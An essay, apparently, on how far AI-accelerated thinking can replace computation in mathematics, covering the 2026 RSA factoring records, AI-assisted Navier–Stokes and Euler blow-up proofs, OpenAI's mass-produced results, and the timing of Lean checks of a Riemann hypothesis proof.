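Ideas have done much less to shorten the proof that four colours are enough for any map, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced in 1976. They listed small arrangements of regions, known as configurations, and showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain one of them. They then used a computer to show that a smallest counterexample can't contain any of them, because one could always colour a smaller map and extend the colouring to the whole. The program goes through the possible colourings of the ring of regions around each configuration. A ring of 14 regions has 199,291 essentially different colourings, and each further region roughly triples the number.

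Appel and Haken's published list had 1,834 configurations, which they later cut to fewer than 1,500. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the list to 633 and replaced more than 300 rules in the accompanying argument with 32. Georges Gonthier used the same 633 configurations in the formal proof he completed in 2005. In 2010 John Steinberger used a longer list, of 2,822, that allowed a simpler test of each configuration. All these proofs still need a computer.

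Two decades of thought therefore cut the list to about a third, but faster machines saved more time. Appel and Haken used over 1,000 hours of computer time, whereas a workstation of the 1990s could do the 1997 check in hours, and current computers are far faster. The calculation stopped causing delays without anyone having to find a proof that avoided it.

### AI systems that improve the calculation

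AI can also improve the programs that do the calculating. In 2025 researchers at Nvidia presented SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents rewrite SAT solvers. Starting from solvers in the 2024 SAT Competition, the agents changed the code, checked that the new version still gave correct answers, ran it on test problems and kept the changes that helped. The resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition. AlphaEvolve, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, had worked on pieces of code a few hundred lines long, but SATLUTION's agents revised whole solvers of tens of thousands of lines.

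Beating the next year's winner is impressive, but it is closer to one year of ordinary progress than to the twenty years in Fichte and colleagues' test. It also looks small compared with the roughly 500-fold saving that Heule and Scheucher achieved by reformulating one problem about hexagons. Making the improvement also takes calculation. A competition has about 400 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, so fully testing one new version can take up to 556 CPU-hours.

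A new mathematical idea may save less computing time than good programming. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's when both are applied repeatedly to 4,096 × 4,096 tables.

### The factoring records of 2026

The RSA challenge numbers are products of two large secret primes, published as a test of factoring methods. The methods behind the records all look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For example, 1,649 can be factored using 41², which leaves a remainder of 32 on division by 1,649, and 43², which leaves 200. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but 32 × 200 is 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. Their difference, 34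 × 194, is therefore a multiple of 1,649, and the largest common factor of 34 and 1,649 is 17. For a number with hundreds of digits, a long search called sieving collects billions of useful remainders, and linear algebra then finds a combination whose product is a square.

On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the job took 643 GPU-days to choose the polynomials that set up the search, 3,813 for sieving and 467 for linear algebra. It finished in about two weeks and would have cost about $414,000 at market prices. Lu used the number field sieve, the same method used for the earlier records. Cognition's Devin agents helped him adapt an existing open-source program to GPUs and tune it, and he estimated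 that this made sieving about ten times cheaper.

Sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that he had factored an 896-bit number with Claude. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis used idle GPUs. The online tracker *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes these records to "faster engineering, not a math break".

How much the engineering saved depends on the comparison. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team behind the 2020 record, expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as his team's number. The 2020 calculation used about 2,700 core-years, so the old program would have needed about 8,000 for RSA-260. At 0.76 to 5 cents per core-hour, the range used earlier for the Lean verification, that computation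 would have cost about $530,000 to $3.5 million. Lu's version therefore saved between a fifth and nine-tenths of that cost.

Amdahl's law also applies within the calculation. If the other stages took as much computing time as before, cutting the time for sieving by a factor of ten cut the total by a factor of about eight. Sieving still accounts for 77% of the GPU time, so even if it took no time, the total would fall only by a further factor of 4.4.

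The records came from thinking of better ways to use machines. GPUs had been available for years, but rewriting the program for them took long, specialised work. Agents made this work easier but did not yet do all of it. In *quadratic sieve*, Lawrence describes building a factoring program for a GPU with OpenAI's Codex. He found Codex strong at coding, but it needed help deciding how to divide its effort between programming, gathering data and theory.

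Engineering of this kind, like extra hardware, is limited by how steeply the work of factoring grows with the size of the number. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, factoring an 896-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much work as factoring an 862-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. Near 862 bits, a tenfold saving makes it possible to factor numbers about 80 bits longer, whether it comes from better programming or ten times as many chips. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2,048-bit number, the size in common use, is 35 billion times harder to factor than the current record.

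A better method changes the formula for the number of steps. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) describes factoring RSA-155, a 512-bit number, on GPUs with the quadratic sieve, the predecessor of the number field sieve. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* mentions 1,081,344 processor cores at the largest scale, the number in 64 Nvidia H100 chips. Ignoring constant factors, the quadratic sieve needs only about 4 times as many steps as the number field sieve at 512 bits, so enough hardware can make up for the slower method. The ratio rises to about 640 at 896 bits and about 800 million at 2,048 bits.

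AI has begun to work on the methods too. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure. But understanding a calculation better doesn't always shorten it. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) covers AI-generated papers from Google that proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, how long the number field sieve takes, but did not make it faster.

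### Estimating the elasticity

If each tenfold increase in the thinking put into a method cuts the calculation it needs by the same factor each time, thinking and calculation have an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Two decades of steady percentage gains in optimisation solvers roughly fit this pattern, but they don't prove it, because none of these studies recorded how much thinking each gain took. If research effort grew quickly over the period, each further gain was taking more work.

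The time leap test suggests an elasticity somewhat below 1. In the formula, an elasticity below 1 means that each input becomes more valuable when there is more of the other, and the new solvers gained far more from the new computer than the old solvers did. However, developers tune solvers to current machines, which could produce the same pattern.

For a single theorem, the elasticity can take almost any value. It has been low for the four-colour theorem, where twenty years of work removed only about two-thirds of the cases. It is above 1 when a finite amount of thinking makes a calculation unnecessary, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would for Helfgott's ladder. For the Goldbach problem it changed over time, because extra machines were of no use until the threshold came within their reach. An elasticity of about 1 is a reasonable guess for widely used kinds of calculation, but it is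 little help in predicting how long a particular proof will take.

Faster thinking also changes which shortcuts are worth looking for. Suppose that, in the project with 90 weeks of thinking and 10 weeks of calculation, another 90 weeks of thinking would make the calculation ten times shorter. No human team would spend 90 weeks to save nine. If AI makes thinking 100 times faster, the same search for a shortcut takes less than a week, and the project takes 2.8 weeks instead of 10.9, a speed-up of 36 times instead of 9.2. A second tenfold reduction would not be worthwhile if it took ten times as much thinking as the first, because it would take nine weeks and save less than one.

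## The fluid equations: proofs with and without heavy numerical work

The thresholds for the Goldbach problem fell over more than half a century, while computers were also improving. In 2026, several groups worked within months of each other on a family of problems about whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. They had the same generation of machines and AI models, but some relied on long arguments and others on numerical calculation. Their results are therefore a rough natural experiment on whether thinking can replace calculation.

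### Blow-up with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that nothing can compress, which is nearly true of water:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

In this equation, u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The parcel's velocity changes both because the flow changes over time and because the parcel moves to places where the flow is different. The term νΔu is the fluid's internal friction, or viscosity, which smooths sharp differences in velocity. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations.

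A solution blows up if the flow starts out smooth but something in it becomes infinite after a finite time. In the Navier–Stokes equations, the fluid's speed must become infinite, while in the Euler equations it is enough for the velocity to change infinitely sharply from one point to the next. Howlett (2026), in *Humans and AI race to 'blow up' math's toughest equations*, compares a blow-up to a tiny tornado suddenly swirling through a cup of coffee.

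The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, which is one of its Millennium Prize Problems. Under the official statement, a blow-up with a smooth outside force counts as a solution. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out because they assume it makes no difference. Howlett describes the forced version as a controversial loophole in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*

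The force makes the problem easier because it can absorb any smooth error in the construction, which an unforced proof would have to eliminate completely. Anyone can pick an incompressible flow, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over the force, so a forced flow that blows up is trivial to find if the force may blow up too. The difficulty, as OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains, is to choose the flow so that its enormous terms cancel and leave a smooth force.

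### From a numerical profile to an exact solution

The more "mainstream" approach, as Tao (2026) calls it, uses a computer to help eliminate the error. Mathematicians first look for a self-similar flow, which keeps its shape while it shrinks and speeds up. The formula for such a flow combines a fixed profile with powers of the time left before the blow-up. Putting that formula into the fluid equations gives an equation for the profile alone. Time no longer appears in this equation, and nothing has to become infinite. Quanta Magazine (2022) explains how this let Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou study a singularity indirectly, by zooming in on an earlier moment at the right rate.

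A simulation or a neural network then finds a profile that nearly satisfies the new equation, and interval arithmetic rigorously bounds the remaining error. The last step is to prove that an exact solution lies close by. The equation x² = 2 is a much simpler example of how this works. The number 1.414 nearly solves it, since its square, 1.999396, is 0.000604 too small. Above 1.4, x² grows at least 2.8 times as fast as x, so an exact solution lies within 0.000604/2.8, or about 0.00022, of 1.414.

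For a fluid, the unknown is a velocity field instead of one number. The counterpart of the 2.8 is an estimate showing that small disturbances to the profile die away quickly enough. The estimate has to cover every form a disturbance could take, so it can require much more calculation than finding the profile.

If some disturbances grow instead, a simulation tends to drift away from the profile and may never find it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that nearly all the singularities found so far have been stable. But Charlie Fefferman, who formulated the prize problem, says many people expect singularities in the realistic equations to be unstable. A neural network can search for a profile directly, without following a flow through time, and one group has used this method to find unstable candidates in simpler fluid equations.

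In 2022, Chen and Hou completed a computer-assisted proof of blow-up for the Euler equations in a cylinder with a solid wall. They had spent a few years just finding a self-similar version of a blow-up scenario from 2013. The wall helps confine the singularity, so the same question is harder in free space.

On September 7, 2026, Anima Anandkumar's group at Caltech released a candidate singularity for the unforced Euler equations in free space. *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing*, a post on her blog (Tensorial Professor, 2026), describes the method. Neural networks trained on this problem had often settled on a trivial solution, so the group added constraints that steered theirs towards more interesting ones. They then refitted the profile with splines, functions joined from simple pieces, because these allow tight certified bounds. They also found that the flow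 near the singularity runs outwards, which should help damp disturbances.

The group has not yet proved that the profile is stable. Tao called the candidate promising but wrote that a rigorous proof of stability "may still require enormous computational and theoretical effort". If he is right, the proof may take more work than finding the profile did.

### Building a flow from layers of waves

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needs no computed profile. Tao (2026) outlines the idea in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The construction starts with a smooth flow and the force that produces it. It then adds a small, rapidly oscillating wave that makes the flow more extreme as the blow-up time approaches but barely changes the force. This step is repeated endlessly with finer and finer waves. If the changes to the force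 shrink fast enough, the total force remains smooth while the flow becomes singular.

Fine waves are useful here because they can be steep without being large. The curve sin(kx)/k has a maximum slope of 1 for every k, but its height is only 1/k, which is a thousandth of a unit at k = 1,000. In the fluid, each wave starts out even smaller. It grows because neighbouring layers of the larger flow slide past each other, which is called shear, and it then provides the shear that amplifies the next wave.

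Making this rigorous takes a long series of estimates. But the estimates hold for all sufficiently fine waves, and the mathematician can choose waves as fine as necessary, so nobody has to compute a particular flow to many decimal places.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used the method to make the Euler equations blow up under a force that was not fully smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic set out to do the same with a smooth force, with much help from language models. Scientific American reports that progress was slow for most of a year, until they obtained the Euler result on August 15. They released it on September 7 with a Lean version and proofs for two simpler equations. *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, by Alpöge and Buckmaster, treats one of these, in which differences in temperature drive the fluid. The temperature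 stays bounded, but its gradient becomes infinite. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu wrote up the proof for the other equation, which describes a fluid seeping through a porous material.

Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks rewriting the proofs to make them readable, but released them before finishing. According to Tao, they called an early version "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". Faster computers would not have shortened this work, because it consisted of reading and rewriting.

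By the time of this release, OpenAI's agents had found a proof for the Euler equations with no force. Earlier unforced proofs in free space, including Shkoller's *Incompressible Euler Blowup at the C^{1,1/3} Threshold* (March 2026), needed starting flows that were not fully smooth. Nearly 100 agents worked on the smooth case for about 50 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

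The proof in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* also adds ever finer waves in stages, but every stage has to be an exact solution because there is no force to absorb an error. For each new wave, the proof adds a series of corrections until the remaining error is small, then shows that one further correction cancels it exactly. This last step follows from general estimates, whereas in the numerical route it depends on a computed profile and computed bounds. All the waves are present from the start, but they are so small that their infinite sum is a smooth initial flow.

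### OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on September 1. After they solved the Euler problem, it moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Some groups tried to show that smooth flows always stay smooth, and others looked for a blow-up. OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the forced proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

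Credit is disputed. Buckmaster questions whether OpenAI drew on his and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models.

The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes thinner. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and the highest speeds grow like τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. If h is 0.005, then when τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the radius shrinks by a factor of 100 and the highest speeds rise by a factor of about 105. The core's energy still falls, to about 1/87 of its earlier value, because so little fluid is moving that fast.

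The vortex nearly satisfies the equations in its core, and a simple circling flow satisfies them far from the axis. But in the ring between the two, sustaining the flow would require a force that becomes infinite. The proof adds short-lived, rapidly oscillating pulses in this ring. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, and the shear of the vortex makes it grow. The pulses carry momentum to where it is needed, which removes the infinite part of the required force. Further corrections make the remaining force smooth.

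OpenAI calls this an analytical proof. Estimates, not simulations, determine the size of the ring and the properties of the pulses. Quanta Magazine notes that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, because AI systems can change the meaning of an argument when they translate it. A Lean proof can establish a theorem without confirming every step of the written proof, which is the one that shows how the construction avoids numerical work.

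The agents may still have used calculation to find the proof, since they could run code. OpenAI does not say how much code they ran, but it reports that they produced about 130 billion output tokens (word fragments) while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents had all worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 41 tokens a second. Large models commonly write a few tens of tokens a second, so the agents probably spent little of their time waiting for programs to finish. They could have spent more time waiting if this unreleased model writes much faster.

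Writing and checking the proof in Lean took 17 of the 105 hours from launch to verified proof, or 16%. The writing counts as thinking, so the checking alone took a smaller share. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would add up to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent, compared with about seven months for the Euler proof.

### The unforced proofs of November

On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof for the unforced Euler equations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao describes both proofs as heavily AI-assisted and notes that both have Lean versions.

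The Navier–Stokes proof starts with an approximate solution computed numerically, then shows that an exact one lies nearby. The solution is discretely self-similar, which means that its shape changes but returns, smaller and faster, at shorter and shorter intervals. The computer therefore has to find a whole cycle of motion instead of one fixed profile, which adds time as a dimension of the calculation.

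Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the paper has 79 pages and the Lean version about 600,000 lines. Lean verifies that the equations blow up if a numerical profile with the required properties exists. The theorem therefore also depends on numerical work, which has to show that there is such a profile. This work consists of the profile data, which form the proof's certificate, and a separate check in interval arithmetic with 128-bit numbers (about 38 decimal digits).

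On November 21, neither the certificate nor the interval-arithmetic check was public. In place of the certificate, the paper gave a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file) and a promise to release the certificate soon. Once it is released, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the data, but until then nobody can learn anything about the profile from the hash. Buckmaster explained that "after last time, we couldn't risk waiting", which is also why the write-up was unpolished.

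Neither Tao nor Faisal says how much computing the calculation required. Less than eleven weeks passed between the September papers and the November proof, so the calculation took no longer than that unless it had begun earlier. Once the certificate and the checking program are public, other people can time the check, but they won't know how long the search for the profile took, including failed attempts, unless Alpöge and Buckmaster report it.

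It is also unclear which method the November Euler proof uses. Tao calls the proof human-readable and mentions numerical work only for Navier–Stokes. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used layers of waves for the forced Euler equations, so they may have used them again, but that is a guess.

### Where argument replaced calculation

| Result | Equations | Outside force | How the flow arises | Numerical work in the proof |
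|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Hou, 2022 | Euler, with a wall | none | computed profile | rigorous error bounds |
| Anandkumar's group, September 2026 | Euler | none | neural network | certified bounds; stability unproved |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster, September 2026 | Euler | smooth | layers of waves | none reported |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Euler | none | layers of waves | none reported |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | smooth | vortex and pulses | none reported |
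| Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, November 2026 | Euler | none | not reported | not reported |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster, November 2026 | Navier–Stokes | none | computed profile | certificate and interval-arithmetic check |

The two Navier–Stokes proofs solve different problems, so comparing them is not a fair test of thinking against calculation. OpenAI's agents could leave a smooth error in the force, but Alpöge and Buckmaster could not. Alpöge and Buckmaster may have needed more calculation because their problem was harder, not because they lacked ideas.

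The unforced Euler equations in free space allow a better comparison. In the same week of September, Anandkumar's group had a numerical candidate that might still need an enormous calculation, while OpenAI had a complete proof by argument. That proof, which settled whether smooth flows can blow up, took 100 agents about two days.

The calculation might still provide something that the argument didn't. OpenAI's blow-up starts from a flow with waves prepared at every scale. Anandkumar's group is looking for a stable blow-up, which many slightly different starting flows would also reach. Finding one would reveal more about how fluids behave.

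Viscosity is a likely reason the unforced Navier–Stokes proof still needed calculation. It damps a wave at a rate proportional to the square of the wave's frequency. In the time viscosity takes to reduce one wave to about a third of its size, it shrinks a wave ten times finer by a factor of roughly 10⁴³. In the Euler proof, tiny waves present from the start can persist until the flow amplifies them. In a viscous fluid, most of these waves would die out before the flow could amplify them. OpenAI's forced proof avoids this problem because the outside force can start new pulses right up to the blow-up.

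Someone may still find an argument that needs neither the force nor the numerical profile. Tao calls the numerical strategy "one of the expected paths" to the result, so there may be others. But Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had powerful AI models, knew the layered method as well as almost anyone and were in a hurry, still chose to calculate. They probably expected that to be faster than finding an idea that would make the calculation unnecessary.

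## What the AI results of 2026 show about time and compute

The fluid equations are one small family of problems, and they attracted unusual effort. OpenAI provided a much broader sample on October 6, 2026, when it published 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so about 9% led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions come to about 234, or 6% of the problems given to the model.

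Most of the results needed only one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the compute for an average result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. The forced Navier–Stokes proof had cost millions of dollars.

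### What the three hours leave out

The three hours measure compute, so the elapsed time may have been shorter if the model followed several lines of reasoning at once. They also exclude the roughly 3,600 failures. If each failure used as much compute as a success, OpenAI used about 32 hours of compute per published result, which costs $1,100 to $11,000 by the same conversion. The true figure could be higher, because a model can stop when it finds a proof but may use all the compute it is allotted when it doesn't.

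Some results also took much more compute than the average. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly the primes are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter have real part exactly 1/2. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI says it did not use its standard procedure for this result, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that the model used far more than three hours of compute.

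Not all of the results were independent. One 62-page proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in rational numbers. It relies on two other new papers from the same release, so its total time and compute include theirs.

An earlier release has similar gaps. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) puts the token cost at under $2,000 per problem but points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The token cost also leaves out the time of OpenAI's staff, who helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

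### Which results needed outside calculation

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 372 results needed calculation beyond the model's own reasoning. The best clue is that 78 of them (21%) are counterexamples, which a computer search can sometimes find, while most of the others are general proofs. This is only a rough guide, because a mathematician can also construct a counterexample by argument alone, and a general theorem can need a long case check, as the empty hexagon theorem did.

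Suppose that every counterexample needed a three-hour search, as long as the thinking took, and that no other result needed a search. Calculation would then take up 17% of the total time for the 372 results, and faster thinking could speed up the batch by at most 5.8 times. If each search took only ten minutes, calculation would take up 1.2% of the time and the maximum speed-up would be 87 times. Both percentages apply to projects in which an AI model already does the thinking. If people had done the thinking and needed 300 times as long, even the three-hour searches would have taken up less than 0.1% of the total time.

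The small compute budget probably kept proofs that need heavy calculation out of the sample. The Pythagorean proof ran for two days on 800 cores, so a model with a few hours of compute could not have completed it, however good its approach was.

The unsolved problems are harder to interpret, because a success rate doesn't show whether the model lacked an idea, ran out of budget or needed a calculation that it couldn't run. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The choice of problems and the budget for each could easily account for most of that difference.

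A better test would be to give the same model the unsolved problems again, once with ten times as much thinking and once with a large cluster for calculation, and compare the number of new solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark of open problems that would suit such a test. Each model gets four attempts at a problem, with up to a million output tokens per attempt, and can run Python and search the web. The token budget limits the model's thinking but doesn't directly limit its calculation. Running the benchmark with and without Python would show how many solutions depend on it.

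An important theorem about an algorithm can leave the running time of real calculations unchanged, as one of the October results shows. It concerns the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies, which programs that test Mersenne primes use to square large numbers. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n numbers, and the new one reduces the log n factor to log n to the power 0.9999999999999. For a billion numbers, this would save less than one part in a trillion even if the new method had no overhead. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) does not expect anyone to use the new method in practice soon, though he thinks the ideas in such papers could eventually have practical value.

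### AlphaEvolve and calculation inside the loop

In Epoch AI's benchmark, a program checks each proposed solution once the model has finished. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system from 2025, runs a program after every proposal. A language model writes code that constructs a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points, and a separate program runs the code and scores the object. AlphaEvolve keeps the code with the best scores and gives it to the model to improve, so each round has to wait for the previous round's calculation.

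Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Often the model wrote a program to search for a construction within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, instead of writing down the construction directly. A single call to the model could start a search through millions of candidates.

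If the model took one minute (an invented figure) to write a program that ran for 100 seconds, calculation would take up 62% of each round. A model that wrote instantly would make the rounds only 1.6 times faster. Extra machines could test more programs at once but wouldn't shorten the search in any one round. A better model could still finish much sooner if its thinking reduced the number of rounds, and so the amount of calculation, it needed.

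AlphaEvolve needs problems with a score that improves gradually, such as finding larger arrangements of points. Half a proof is hard to score. OpenAI's October results were mostly general proofs, so they probably involved much less calculation per result than AlphaEvolve's constructions. Because OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose different kinds of problems, this difference doesn't show that mathematics as a whole needed less calculation in 2026.

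### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Checking a result may require calculation even if finding it did not. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of OpenAI's 372 results. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers without Lean code because they contained a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) cautions that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet applied these tests systematically to the October release. For instance, a valid Lean proof may prove a different statement from the one in the paper.

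The largest test of machine checking so far came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with an internal Claude model. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes leaving a given remainder, such as 3 when divided by 4. It consisted entirely of Lean code, with 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Tao wrote that, on very early analysis, it appeared to use the full power of the Langlands programme, a large body of theory that connects number theory with symmetry.

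To check a proof like this, Lean first compiles the files, translating them into elementary logical steps and running small programs that fill in routine details. A program called the kernel then checks every step. Lean can also export the steps to a single file for independently written checkers. Finally, someone has to confirm that the code proves the intended theorem. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.

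Andrew Sutherland ran most of these checks with Claude Code on the day of the release. His results appear in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC, and the kernel had accepted them all by about 18:17. He also timed two independent checkers on the 62-gigabyte exported proof.

| Checker | Threads | Elapsed time | Total processor time |
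|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | 80 | 27 min 42 s | 37 thread-hours |
| con-leche | 64 | 3 min 15 s | 3.5 thread-hours |

At five cents per thread-hour, the slower check would cost under $2 and the faster one about 17 cents. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes, several times as much as an ordinary laptop has, and Sutherland recommends about 100 for the full set of checks.

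Con-leche used about a tenth of nanoda's processor time, so better programming saved as much time as running nanoda on ten times as many processors would have. This didn't reduce reliability, because con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

Lean's own kernels use only one thread to check an exported file, and they were still running at 22:05 that evening. Lean's official kernel had accepted the export by the following afternoon, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The wait was long because the kernels used a single thread, since con-leche could check the same steps in parallel. By that afternoon, dozens of people had also reported compiling the code successfully. Their checks ran at the same time, so they used more machine time but took no longer.

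Compiling has a greater serial depth than checking. Lean must compile a file's imports before it can compile the file itself. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* (pengowray), the longest chain of imports has 203 files. If every file took ten seconds (another invented figure), compiling the proof would take 20 days on one core and about six hours on 80. Even with unlimited cores, the longest chain would take 34 minutes. Once the steps are compiled, a checker can take them in almost any order, because checking a lemma requires only the statements of earlier lemmas, not their proofs.

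Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, roughly 230 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves the same statements. The length of a first formal proof is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a theorem needs. Line count is a poor guide to running time too. Rubinstein's check of the short version took five hours, far longer than con-leche took for the original, because he ran six checkers, including Lean's own.

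The proof also makes some earlier calculations unnecessary. The 1997 proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture by Deshouillers and colleagues assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which is now a theorem. For a proof of the conjecture, a few minutes of proof checking can therefore replace Platt's partial verification of the hypothesis and most of the check of even numbers behind Helfgott's proof.

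### Writing formal proofs

A proof that takes minutes to check can take weeks to write. The longest example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to translate it into 43.1 million lines of Lean. If checking time grows in proportion to the number of lines, the checker nanoda would need about 70 minutes for this proof and the checker con-leche about eight, which is at most 0.2% of the 24 days. If the writing had been 100 times faster, the slower check would have taken about 17% of the combined writing and checking time.

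Much of the writing was mathematical work. The team had to depart from the published record in 34 significant places, and it also proved a new result in group theory. In one case, a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem had a problem, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes a way around it that a faster computer would not have found.

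The agents could share the work because most of the statements were known in advance. Axiom gave them an initial blueprint, and the project drew on 715 papers and books. One agent could prove a late lemma while another was still proving an earlier lemma that the late one depended on. Researchers looking for a new proof don't have such a list of statements, so extra agents help more with formalising a known theorem than with proving an unknown one.

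Fermat's Last Theorem gives the clearest comparison with human speed. Asher (2026) recalls in *Formalize everything, now!* that Kevin Buzzard received a five-year grant of about £934,000 to formalise its proof. That project aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete formal proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. That is about 166 times faster than the grant's five years, for a larger goal, although the agents could draw on years of human work on Lean and its library.

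Newer theorems can get a formal proof almost at once. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved it on October 18 and put the proof into Lean the next day. The company published both versions on October 26, a week after the formal proof was ready, and neither finding nor checking that proof can explain the delay.

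Formalisation also requires calculation before the final check. An agent typically writes part of a proof, asks Lean to compile it, reads the error messages and tries again. Suppose that a lemma takes an hour of thinking and 20 trial runs of 30 seconds each. Calculation then takes 10 of the 70 minutes, or 14%. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the lemma takes 10.6 minutes, and the agent spends 94% of that time waiting for Lean. Unless the trial runs become faster or fewer, formalisation in this example can speed up at most sevenfold.

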